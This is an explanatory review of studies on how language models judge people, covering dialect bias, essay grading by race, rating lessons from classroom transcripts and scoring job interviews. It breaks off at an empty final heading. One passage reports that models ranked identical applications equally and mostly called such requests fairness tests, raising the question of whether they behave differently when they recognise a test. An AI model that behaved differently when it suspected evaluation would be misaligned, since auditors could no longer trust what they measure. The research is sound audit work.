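A model can be polite about Black people and still associate their dialect with bad qualities. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), which tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. They adapted the matched-guise technique, a form of counterfactual test in which linguists play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like.

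Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English translation. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured how probable the model found words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The comparison can be written as:

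association = average of log [P(word | African American English text) ÷ P(word | standard English text)]

A positive value means that the dialect makes the word more likely. No text mentioned race.

The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". Training on human feedback had improved what models wrote about Black people but had no clear effect on their hidden associations with the dialect. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models gave guilty verdicts 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They also rated speakers of the dialect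 as having lower IQs.

Hofmann and colleagues checked whether the models responded negatively to any departure from standard English, but tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text didn't support that explanation. They also found that texts with more features of African American English produced stronger stereotypes. A test that replaces only one of several such features in a mathematics answer may therefore understate the effect of the whole dialect.

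### What newer models do

Newer models still show the pattern, but its size depends greatly on the test. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the probability test on ten open models in a housing context. Negative words such as "shady" were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English. This effect is small (about 0.18 standard deviations) and only modestly larger than the differences found when the text stated a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue.

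The varieties of English that were hardest for the models to predict also received the most negative words, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that unfamiliarity causes the bias, but the correlation is based on only four varieties.

Direct ratings show larger gaps. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B to rate the same kind of paired tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, by about 0.6–0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. Ratings for determination hardly differed. When a model rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

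Comparative judgement could make a dialect more conspicuous by placing it next to standard English. Rating tweets for articulacy is different from marking essays, so a company that ranks essays by comparing them would need to run the test on its own material.

The study also found that the advice to mention dialect in the instruction does not always work. In side-by-side comparisons, telling GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 which tweet was in which dialect increased the gaps. Asking for fair ratings often helped, but the results varied between runs. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions the same ratings, which narrowed the gaps on some traits and widened them on others.

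A more recent commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, made the associations openly. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, had it choose three of six adjectives for the writer of each text in 15 matched pairs. It chose "lazy" for ten writers in African American English and three in standard English, and "intelligent" for seven and 14 respectively. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini showed a much smaller gap. With only 15 pairs, these are rough indications, and some pairs differed in slang as well as dialect, as when "exhausted" became "tired as hell".

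### Essay scores by race

Scores by race are an indirect measure of dialect bias, because many Black students write school essays in standard English, but they show whether a model changes the racial gaps in human raters' scores. In a June 2024 draft described by The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8–12. The model had the human raters' scoring guide but no scored sample essays.

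| Average score, out of 6 | Human raters | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The difference was also about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students, so the gaps between those three groups were roughly the same in GPT-4o's scores as in the human raters' scores. GPT-4o reduced Asian American students' lead over the overall average from 0.6 points to 0.4. Johnson and Zhang considered this reduction unfair and couldn't explain it.

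One likely contributor is that the model rarely gives top scores. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave that score to only three. This would lower scores most for the group with the most strong writers, even if the model applied the same standard to every group.

Burleigh and colleagues, using a different set of essays, found a gap of 0.71 standard deviations between GPT-4o's scores for Asian or Pacific Islander students and its scores for Black students. The human scores had a gap in the same direction, and GPT-4o's average for each group was close to the human average. GPT-4o's scores were less spread out than the human scores, so the same gap in points is larger in standard deviations. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o added a bias against Black students, but they don't rule out a bias it shares with human raters.

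In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, a follow-up at ETS, Badola, Zhang and Li found that language models struggled to identify a student's race from an essay. They also added machine-written essays to a scorer's training data for groups with few real essays. This could reduce the differences between human and machine scores even when the guesses about race attached to the essays were wrong. A shortage of training examples may therefore explain some gaps in trained scorers, though not in a model that scores by instruction alone.

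Other tests state the student's race outright, and their results conflict. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT scored an essay higher when the instruction called the student "White" than when it called the student "Black". Burleigh and colleagues cite a study in which students described as either Black or white scored higher than those described as Hispanic or whose race was not given. The Hechinger Report describes research in which comments on identical essays gave some groups of students more praise and less criticism, so those students could miss advice they needed.

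### Should a rubric reward standard English?

Whether a lower mark for dialect is an error depends on what the essay is meant to measure. If it should show command of standard written English, "They is not the same" is relevant evidence. The best argument for including that skill is that universities, employers and distant readers expect it, and many students learn it at school. If a teacher never marks it, a student may first learn of the expectation when a job application is rejected. The rubric can also make the criterion explicit, as in Texas, where conventions earn separate points.

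The best argument against marking students down for using African American English is that the dialect has its own grammar. A student who writes "They be similar" is following a rule of that grammar, so it is inaccurate to call the sentence wrong or unclear. Children whose families speak something close to standard English also start with an advantage that has nothing to do with their ideas. And if employers' expectations partly reflect prejudice against the dialect, grades based on those expectations will reflect that prejudice too.

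Both sides can accept that the answer depends on what the score is for. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) ask test developers to document how the rubric relates to the definition of the skill. A criterion for standard English is easy to justify in a formal writing course but would need an explanation in a history or mathematics course.

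Suppose a student is asked whether schools should allow phones, and writes: "Yes. My mom be at work till six, and the office don't never pick up. If something happen, I can't reach nobody." A matched version in standard English reads: "Yes. My mom is usually at work till six, and the office never picks up. If something happens, I can't reach anybody." The first rubric below covers only argument, and the second adds two points for standard English.

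| Criterion | Original | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear position (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| Relevant reason (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| Specific support (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply to an opposing view (1 point) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, argument only** | **3 out of 4** | **3 out of 4** |
| Standard English (2 points) | 0 | 2 |
| **Total, with standard English** | **3 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** |

People can reasonably disagree about the two-point gap under the second rubric. But if a model gave the original only 2 out of 4 for argument because of its grammar, the score would be wrong under both rubrics. The score would also be wrong if the model denied the student the point for support because it missed that *be* means the mother is regularly at work.

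Separate marks for argument and language would let a teacher look for such mistakes, which a single overall mark would hide. Models may be able to distinguish argument from language to some extent, as Llama 3.1 70B did with English learners' grammar and cohesion in tests by Kucia and colleagues. A school could check whether its model does this with dialect by having it score matched pairs like this one and comparing the marks for argument.

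## Lessons rated from transcripts of classroom talk

A transcript of a lesson records what people said but leaves out their facial expressions, their tone of voice, the work on the board and signs that a child has stopped listening. Someone rating the lesson from a transcript therefore lacks some of what they are supposed to judge, unlike someone marking an essay. Researchers have tried to rate teaching from transcripts anyway, because trained observers are expensive and most teachers have no regular access to expert coaching.

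### How trained observers rate a lesson

Most of this research uses one of two rubrics. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) covers teaching in general. Its preschool version has ten dimensions in three groups: emotional support, classroom organization and instructional support. An observer watches for about 15 minutes and scores each dimension from 1 to 7. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers only mathematics lessons, and observers score its items from 1 to 3 for every seven and a half minutes of teaching. On the item for remediation of student errors, a teacher who finds out why a student went wrong scores higher than one who only corrects the answer.

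*I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight raters in Hong Kong learned to use CLASS. After a two-day course, they scored two sets of five videos, and the trainer discussed the differences with them after each set. Their agreement with a certified trainer, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. Raters find some qualities harder to agree on. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch, 2023) reports a correlation between human raters of 0.55 at best for instructional support.

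The largest public collection of American lesson transcripts with such ratings comes from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, which recorded 317 teachers of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics between 2010 and 2013. Nineteen CLASS raters and 63 MQI raters scored the lessons from video.

### ChatGPT as a teacher coach in 2023

Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, gave segments of these transcripts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. On six of the seven items they tested, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the raters' was between −0.11 and 0.17, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was highest for behaviour management, at 0.35 with the shortest prompt. Adding descriptions of low, middle and high ratings reduced it to 0.23, and asking the model to give reasons before its score reduced it to 0.07. The model tended to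 give the same score for an item regardless of what happened in the lesson.

The model's advice was not much better. Two mathematics teachers judged 36 of its suggestions for getting students to reason more, and found that 82% recommended something the teacher in the transcript was already doing. The model also mistook gaps in the recording for events in the classroom. When a transcript marked a student's words as inaudible, the model commented that the student might feel ignored.

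### Newer models, item by item

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and models trained for the task do much better. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) used ratings from the American collection to train models that process a lesson sentence by sentence and score 25 CLASS and MQI items. On CLASS, the scores from the best three models correlated with the experts' scores at above 0.65. On MQI, these models agreed with the raters more closely than the raters, on average, agreed with one another. The same comparison can't be made for CLASS in these data because only one person rated each lesson with it.

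Most schools could not train a model like this and would have to prompt a general one. In August 2025, Fong and colleagues prompted GPT-5, which has since been superseded. They gave it the CLASS manual and 16 practice transcripts with human scores and notes, then had it rate 71 more transcripts from Hong Kong kindergartens.

| CLASS dimension | Human average | GPT-5 average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
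| Positive climate | 5.44 | 4.28 | 0.44 |
| Absence of negative climate | 6.96 | 5.87 | 0.09 |
| Teacher sensitivity | 5.18 | 4.89 | 0.31 |
| Regard for student perspectives | 4.39 | 3.69 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour management | 5.31 | 5.45 | 0.16 |
| Productivity | 5.34 | 5.30 | 0.03 |
| Instructional learning formats | 4.71 | 4.65 | 0.14 |
| Concept development | 2.43 | 2.83 | 0.13 |
| Quality of feedback | 3.32 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
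| Language modelling | 3.07 | 3.32 | 0.14 |

Across all ten dimensions together, GPT-5 and the human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.68, which meets the usual standard for CLASS. But that figure is misleading because the dimensions have very different averages. Nearly every classroom scores high on the absence of negativity and low on concept development, and a scorer can get that right without reading any transcript. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, which assumes that the kappa used quadratic weights, a scorer that gave every classroom GPT-5's average on each dimension would have reached about 0.69. The same effect may inflate the human raters' agreement with their trainer.

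The correlations in the table are a better test of whether GPT-5 could distinguish one classroom from another, and most are close to zero. With 71 transcripts, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the order of the dimensions is also uncertain.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared model ratings with both expert ratings and student learning. They prompted 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Google's LearnLM, to rate lessons from the American collection. They measured learning by each teacher's value-added, an estimate of how far students' test results exceeded what their earlier results predicted. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts'. A model's scores for different items were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were, which suggests that each score partly reflected a general impression of the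 lesson.

Models that agreed better with the experts didn't agree better with value-added, and many of their ratings were negatively related to it. Combining several models often made this worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only the cases in which three models agreed. They estimate that the choice of model and instruction reliably accounts for only 15% of the error, so a school is unlikely to solve the problem by trying other models or instructions.

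Value-added is a demanding standard for a rating of one short excerpt. Even the experts' ratings had rank correlations with it of only 0.02 to 0.12 on the four items that Hardy and Kim analysed. A weak correlation for the models therefore proves little, though the negative correlations are harder to dismiss. Hardy's purpose-trained models did better. As their scores came to agree more closely with the human raters, the scores taken together also agreed more closely with value-added, although this didn't hold for each item separately.

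### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript should contain most of the evidence for items about what people say, such as the quality of a teacher's explanations, imprecise mathematical language or feedback on an answer. Other items depend on what an observer can see in the room, such as children waiting with nothing to do, when judging productivity, or a teacher stopping a quarrel by walking towards it, when judging behaviour management. Warmth is expressed partly in words and partly through the voice and face.

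The Hong Kong results only partly fit this division. GPT-5's correlations were low on all three dimensions of classroom organization, as expected. But they were also low on language modelling, which is almost entirely talk, and highest on positive climate. So even when a transcript contains the evidence, the model may not judge it as a trained observer would.

On average, GPT-5 scored positive climate more than a point lower than people did. A model that can't see smiles or hear a friendly tone would likely give lower scores. Fong and colleagues add that the human raters may have been too generous about warmth, which would produce the same gap.

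Rivedal's *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people* describes a study of 92 mathematics lessons in German schools, in which researchers trained models on audio and video as well as text. The models' scores were more reliable than human scores on 11 of 18 indicators, particularly those that depend on language, such as clarity and drawing out students' thinking. Two trained reviewers found the models' scores slightly more plausible overall but preferred the human scores for how teachers set up routines and dealt with disruptions.

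Research transcripts are also better than those a school would produce. Fong and colleagues excluded 83% of their videos, choosing clear recordings and favouring rooms with a single teacher. Bilingual staff then typed the transcripts. Software transcribing a noisy class of 25 would miss more of what was said. Wang and Demszky warned that a model could misinterpret teachers and students who don't speak English fluently, but they didn't test this.

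### From an excerpt to a judgment about a teacher

All these figures describe ratings of excerpts or single lessons, while an appraisal is about a teacher. One excerpt might come from a test review and another from the first lesson on fractions. CLASS therefore normally requires observers to average four to seven observations of a classroom. A model can easily rate a hundred, but that many ratings would not necessarily give an accurate result.

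Suppose a teacher deserves a 5.0 for warmth, and the school flags anyone whose average is below 4.5. This teacher shows warmth mainly through smiles and gestures, so a model that reads transcripts scores each lesson 0.6 too low on average. Its scores also vary at random around that level, with a standard deviation of one point. The typical error of the average is then:

typical error = √(bias² + random error² ÷ number of lessons)

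| Lessons rated | Random error of the average | Bias | Typical error | Chance of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.78 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.61 | 84% |

Averaging the model's ratings over more lessons shrinks the random error towards zero but doesn't change the bias. Because the average settles at 4.4, just below the cut-off, adding lessons makes a wrong flag more likely. Without the bias, the chance of a wrong flag would fall from 31% with one lesson to 2% with 16.

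Lowering the cut-off wouldn't solve this, because the bias depends on how a teacher shows warmth, and teachers who put more of it into words would be marked down less. Adding more models doesn't help if they share the bias, as Hardy and Kim's results suggest they often do. Rating the same lessons repeatedly doesn't help either. A Chilean study, *Validating AI-generated classroom observations*, collected 8,618 ratings from eight models, but they covered only 12 videos. Finding a bias requires comparing the model's scores with those of trained observers who watched the lessons, separately for different kinds of teachers and classes.

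### Feedback for the teacher, scores for the employer

An error rate that is tolerable in private feedback to teachers can be unacceptable in an appraisal. Teachers know what happened in their own lessons and can ignore a comment that is plainly wrong. An administrator who receives only a score can't tell when it is wrong, and may use it to decide on a contract or a promotion.

The trials that found benefits tested M-Powering Teachers, a tool that gives teachers feedback on a single habit, how they take up students' ideas in class. According to Wang and Demszky, it was effective in both one-to-one and online group teaching, and the one-to-one trial reported better instruction and student outcomes. Demszky was also the lead author of both trials, so this is a developer's summary of her own work. The trials are still the most direct evidence that automated analysis of classroom talk can improve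 teaching, but they don't show that a CLASS or MQI score from a model would do the same, since a teacher can act on "you rarely build on students' answers" more easily than on a score of 3 out of 7.

Newer tools give broader feedback. *ClassMind* (2025) describes a system that analyses video of whole lessons and suggests improvements. Teachers who tried it found it useful and easy to use, but raised concerns about privacy and the role of human judgment. Privacy matters more if a school can later use the same recordings to appraise teachers.

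The researchers who build and test these systems advise against using them to appraise teachers. Hardy, whose models matched human raters, considers them unready for high-stakes use and says the results don't justify using general chat models instead. Courtney Bell, a co-author of the German study, told Rivedal that AI's limitations make it "unsuitable for high-stakes decisions". None of these studies followed teachers whose jobs or pay depended on a model's rating, so they provide no evidence of how such ratings would affect teachers.

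### Soft skills on American school transcripts

Students may soon get ratings of this kind too. In July 2026 the New York company Legend.org bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, a group of 400 public and private schools, many of which replace A–F grades with a record of skills. As of September, Legend.org was still developing AI tools to assess academic work and "soft" skills such as communication, collaboration and critical thinking, according to *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026), an article on the education news site The 74. Scott Looney, the consortium's founder, planned to try the tools at one campus of the school he heads. Other schools hadn't announced their plans.

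The software would judge communication from recorded presentations. Matt Sornson, a co-founder of Legend.org, told The 74 that models can assess tone of voice, posture and eye contact. For skills such as self-direction, the software would look for progress across a portfolio of work from several courses. Sornson said that AI would make a first assessment and the teacher would always choose the final grade. But a teacher who sees the software's rating first may be influenced by it, so the final grade wouldn't be an independent check.

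Neither The 74's report nor *A New Chapter for Mastery.org*, a letter to schools from the founders, Sornson and Rasmussen, cites a study that validates the ratings. Looney told The 74 that the tools "will be highly accurate", but he chairs the company's Education Advisory Council, as he announced in *A Letter from Scott Looney*. Sornson and Rasmussen write that almost 3,000 students have entered university with a mastery transcript. Those admissions show that universities accept the transcripts, but they came before the new AI tools.

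Video would supply cues that a transcript lacks, but some of them are irrelevant to the skill being rated. A student who avoids eye contact may be autistic, partially sighted or brought up to think eye contact is rude, and the presentation may be just as clear. Collaboration is also hard to rate, because a finished group project doesn't show who listened, who compromised and who did the work. Educators and researchers are still developing indicators for these skills, so the software has no settled human standard to match. Before using it, schools could have several teachers rate the same portfolios independently to see whether they agree.

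## Job interviews scored from speech and transcripts

Employers already use software of the kind that Legend.org is developing for schools. Applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer, and a program scores what they say. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied a commercial tool that gives each answer up to five points for communication and for one other quality, such as adaptability or composure. The tool scores only the transcript. Other models can process the recording itself, including the speaker's voice.

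### From a spoken answer to a score

To score an interview from a transcript, speech recognition software first turns the recording into text, and a second model then scores the text. In the tool that Avery and colleagues studied, the second model learned from more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. An employer can also ask a general chat model to score the transcript. Either way, the scoring model can't distinguish transcription errors from what the applicant said. If "I led the project" is transcribed as "I left the project", the applicant loses credit for leadership and may seem unreliable.

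The standard measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) measured it for six accents in *The Voice Behind the Words*. In the table, Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognizer. The other three models take audio directly, and the researchers prompted them to transcribe it.

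| Accent | Whisper (small) | Qwen3-Omni | OmniVinci | LFM2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 32.2% |
| Eastern European | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 57.4% |
| Indian | 11.0% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 116.2% |
| Latin American | 10.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 43.1% |
| US | 10.8% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 33.2% |
| Southern British | 10.8% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

LFM2-Audio sometimes replied to a question instead of transcribing it. Its error rate for Indian speakers exceeds 100% because added words count as errors. The other models' error rates varied little between accents, but a rate of 11% would still mean about 33 errors in a two-minute, 300-word answer.

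Real interviews will probably produce more errors than the test did, and the gaps between accents may be wider. The test recordings came from a voice-cloning program, with one male and one female voice for each accent, so the speech was scripted and clean. Cloning may also have weakened the accents. When the three audio models were asked to name the accent, 95% of their answers were US English. The test didn't include dialects or the speech of deaf people.

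A model that takes audio directly doesn't need a transcript, but it also receives the accent, pitch and rhythm that a transcript removes. To test whether these matter, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three models for advice, putting the same questions in different voices. A judge model that saw only the text then compared the replies in pairs. When one of the replies was to an Eastern European voice, the judge found that reply more helpful 142 times and the other more helpful 192 times. Eighteen human judges also ranked the replies to that voice last.

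The study tested advice rather than interview scores, and it used two voices for each accent, so the particular voices may explain the differences. When the judge model rated each reply separately, the differences between accents weren't significant. Still, the models gave worse advice to speakers whose accent they almost never identified, so an employer can't rule out an accent effect by testing whether a model can identify the accent.

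### Indian and British interviews

The words in a transcript can also affect the score, even when the software hears them correctly. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Each recorded answers to five questions typical of a first interview. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, then scored 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5 on four measures:

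- **hireability**, or how likely the person is to get the job and do it well;
- **positive impression**, or how well the person comes across;
- **self-promotion**, or how far the person makes their talents and achievements known;
- **storytelling**, or whether the person describes a past situation, what they did and what came of it.

GPT-4o scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower than the UK ones on all four measures, and Gemini did so on all except self-promotion. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones.

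Rao and colleagues then used a regression to adjust for vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading and the use of hedging and assertive words. The UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling.

They also suggest that the models penalize long sentences, which are common in Indian academic English. Their regression doesn't really support this, because it includes a reading-ease score that itself depends on sentence length:

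reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In the regression, one extra word per sentence lowers hireability by 0.014 points, but it also lowers reading ease by about one point, which raises hireability by 0.016. The two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a preference for longer words. Sentence length is also a doubtful measure of speech because it depends on where Whisper puts the full stops.

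In a separate test, the researchers put names into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a man or a woman, northern or southern India, and a higher or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of region or caste. Gender had a slight effect on two measures, but the effect wasn't significant in follow-up comparisons.

The two tests separate how people answer from the identity their names suggest. The gap between the countries appeared without names, and swapping one Indian name for another made almost no difference. The test used only Indian names, so it can't show whether a British name would have raised the scores. GPT-4o might also have recognized Indian English without a name, and the design doesn't rule out that this affected the scores.

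The largest uncertainty is whether the UK answers were better. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older, and some had probably worked for years. Work experience would help most with storytelling, where the gap was widest, because it gives people more to describe. Recruiters didn't score the same transcripts, so there are no human scores for comparison. Matching the two groups by age and experience, and having recruiters from both countries rate the answers, would show how much of the gap comes from scoring error.

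### Hedged and confident answers

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the content of an answer the same and changing only its style. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) did this with hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems". For each of 100 common interview questions, the researchers prepared a hedged answer and a confident answer with the same information. In each simulated interview, a model scored ten answers in one style on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

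All seven models scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% below the 3.28 average for confident answers. (The paper's abstract gives the penalty as 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored.) Candidates who hedged were also more likely to be rejected or to advance only "with reservations". The researchers tried three ways to reduce the penalty, but some models stayed as biased or became more so.

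Kharchenko and colleagues are especially concerned about women, because women hedge more. But the difference was small in the study of job interviews they cite, where women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. A penalty for heavy hedging would therefore create only a small gap between men's and women's average scores, although it could be serious for any man or woman who hedges a lot. In the ordinary speech that Rao and colleagues recorded, the share of hedging words had no detectable effect on scores.

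Hedging may also be relevant. An engineer who says "I think this will hold" may be less sure than one who says "this will hold", and an employer may reasonably want to know. But some people hedge out of politeness, and a candidate who sounds certain may be wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that AI interviews can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

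### When only the name changes

The best-known tests of hiring bias change the applicant's name but leave the wording alone, and they often find the opposite of what people expect. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each included a résumé and recorded interview answers, which they transcribed with software. They made versions of each application with names, titles and pronouns that suggested an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, then gave each version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

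On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Knowledge at Wharton, describing a later round with 11 models, says the differences were often just a few percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that developers may have overcorrected when trying to remove bias after a model's initial training, but the researchers didn't test this.

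The results are compatible with those of *Invisible Filters* because the two studies measure different things. In the name test, each interview transcript kept nearly the same wording when the name changed. A model could raise a Black applicant's score slightly because of the name and lower it more because of features of the applicant's speech, and a name test would detect only the first effect. Gaebler and colleagues also removed names and pronouns from the real applications. This made little difference to how often each group reached a given score, but other clues to race and gender remained in the text.

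Results also depend on the model. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of short applicant profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Each model answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender. A change since 2023 is plausible, but the evidence of earlier behaviour comes from a single model.

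The results also depend on the form of the test. GPT-3.5 favoured white names when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer about a short profile, but favoured minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate a full application. The two research teams may have used different versions of the model, so the form of the test may not explain the whole reversal.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared three question formats using five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave a yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between racial groups was significant in any format. The models rated applicants with Black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a much smaller effect than the 0.67-point penalty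 for hedging.

The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence that they were hiding a racial preference. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality, and the models then rarely said unprompted that the task was a test.

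### The order in which candidates appear

In those mixed rankings, a candidate's place in the list had at least as large an effect as race. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant, so list order may not matter more than race. Both effects were small, and only the order effect was clearly different from zero.

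Other models have much stronger order effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. The researchers changed each résumé by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger. The models chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. When the models compared four résumés, they were most likely to choose the strongest if it came last.

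One audit found a preference for the first candidate and the other for the last, so no single correction would work for every model. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did with their judge model. This takes two runs for two candidates, but covering every possible order of four candidates would take 24. Both audits used written applications, but an employer who ranks interview transcripts by comparing them would need the same precaution.

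Scoring candidates one at a time avoids the problem, but Roy and colleagues found others. Yes-or-no decisions hid large differences in qualifications. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 when three required qualifications were removed from a résumé, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. Scores were more sensitive but not comparable across models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer who changed models and kept the same cut-off could shortlist very different numbers of people.

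Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes had no significant effect on scores overall, but some individual scores differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other names showed similar gaps in the opposite direction, which suggests inconsistency more than bias against one group, though either puts the lower-scored applicant at a disadvantage.

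### Do the scores predict how people will work?

A score that passes all of these tests may still be useless for choosing employees. The best evidence on prediction comes from Avery and colleagues, who advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024. Of the applicants, 1,019 completed a recorded interview and were scored by both the commercial tool and professional recruiters. The tool used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the answers. The correlation between the tool's scores and the recruiters' scores was 0.43. When four recruiters rated the same 100 candidates, the correlation between the recruiters' scores was 0.66.

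About a year later, the researchers found around 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. They checked whether each person had a new job or role, how senior their latest job was, and whether those who had been unemployed had found work. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores or résumé measures.

Avery and colleagues offer some reasons for the recruiters' poorer results. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced the scores for later ones. Recruiters also used a narrower range of scores than the tool did. In the English university study, however, the language models bunched their marks together. The difference may come from training, since the commercial tool learned from a large number of rated interviews, whereas the university models had only an instruction. The commercial tool's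 success is therefore weak evidence of what an employer would get by pasting transcripts into a chatbot.

The tool also scored both women and applicants from underrepresented minorities about 0.2 standard deviations higher than recruiters did. Using its scores to make shortlists would raise the share of women by more than ten percentage points. The tool received no information about gender or race, although a transcript can contain clues to both. Its better predictions suggest that recruiters underrated some of these applicants, but a tool can predict better overall and still score one group too high.

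People may get jobs because they interview well, which is close to what the tool measures, rather than because they would do the work well. The platform's customers also included more than 60% of the Fortune 100 list of the largest American companies. If other employers screened the same applicants with this tool or a similar one, high scores would predict new jobs partly by helping applicants get them. The seniority measure has another weakness, since applicants who were already senior would tend to remain so.

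To test whether scores predict performance, an employer would have to hire some people without looking at their scores and later compare the scores with the quality of their work. An employer that hires only high scorers never learns how the others would have done. Avery and colleagues' study partly avoids this problem by following applicants regardless of their score, but it doesn't measure their job performance.

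### When AI asks the questions and people decide

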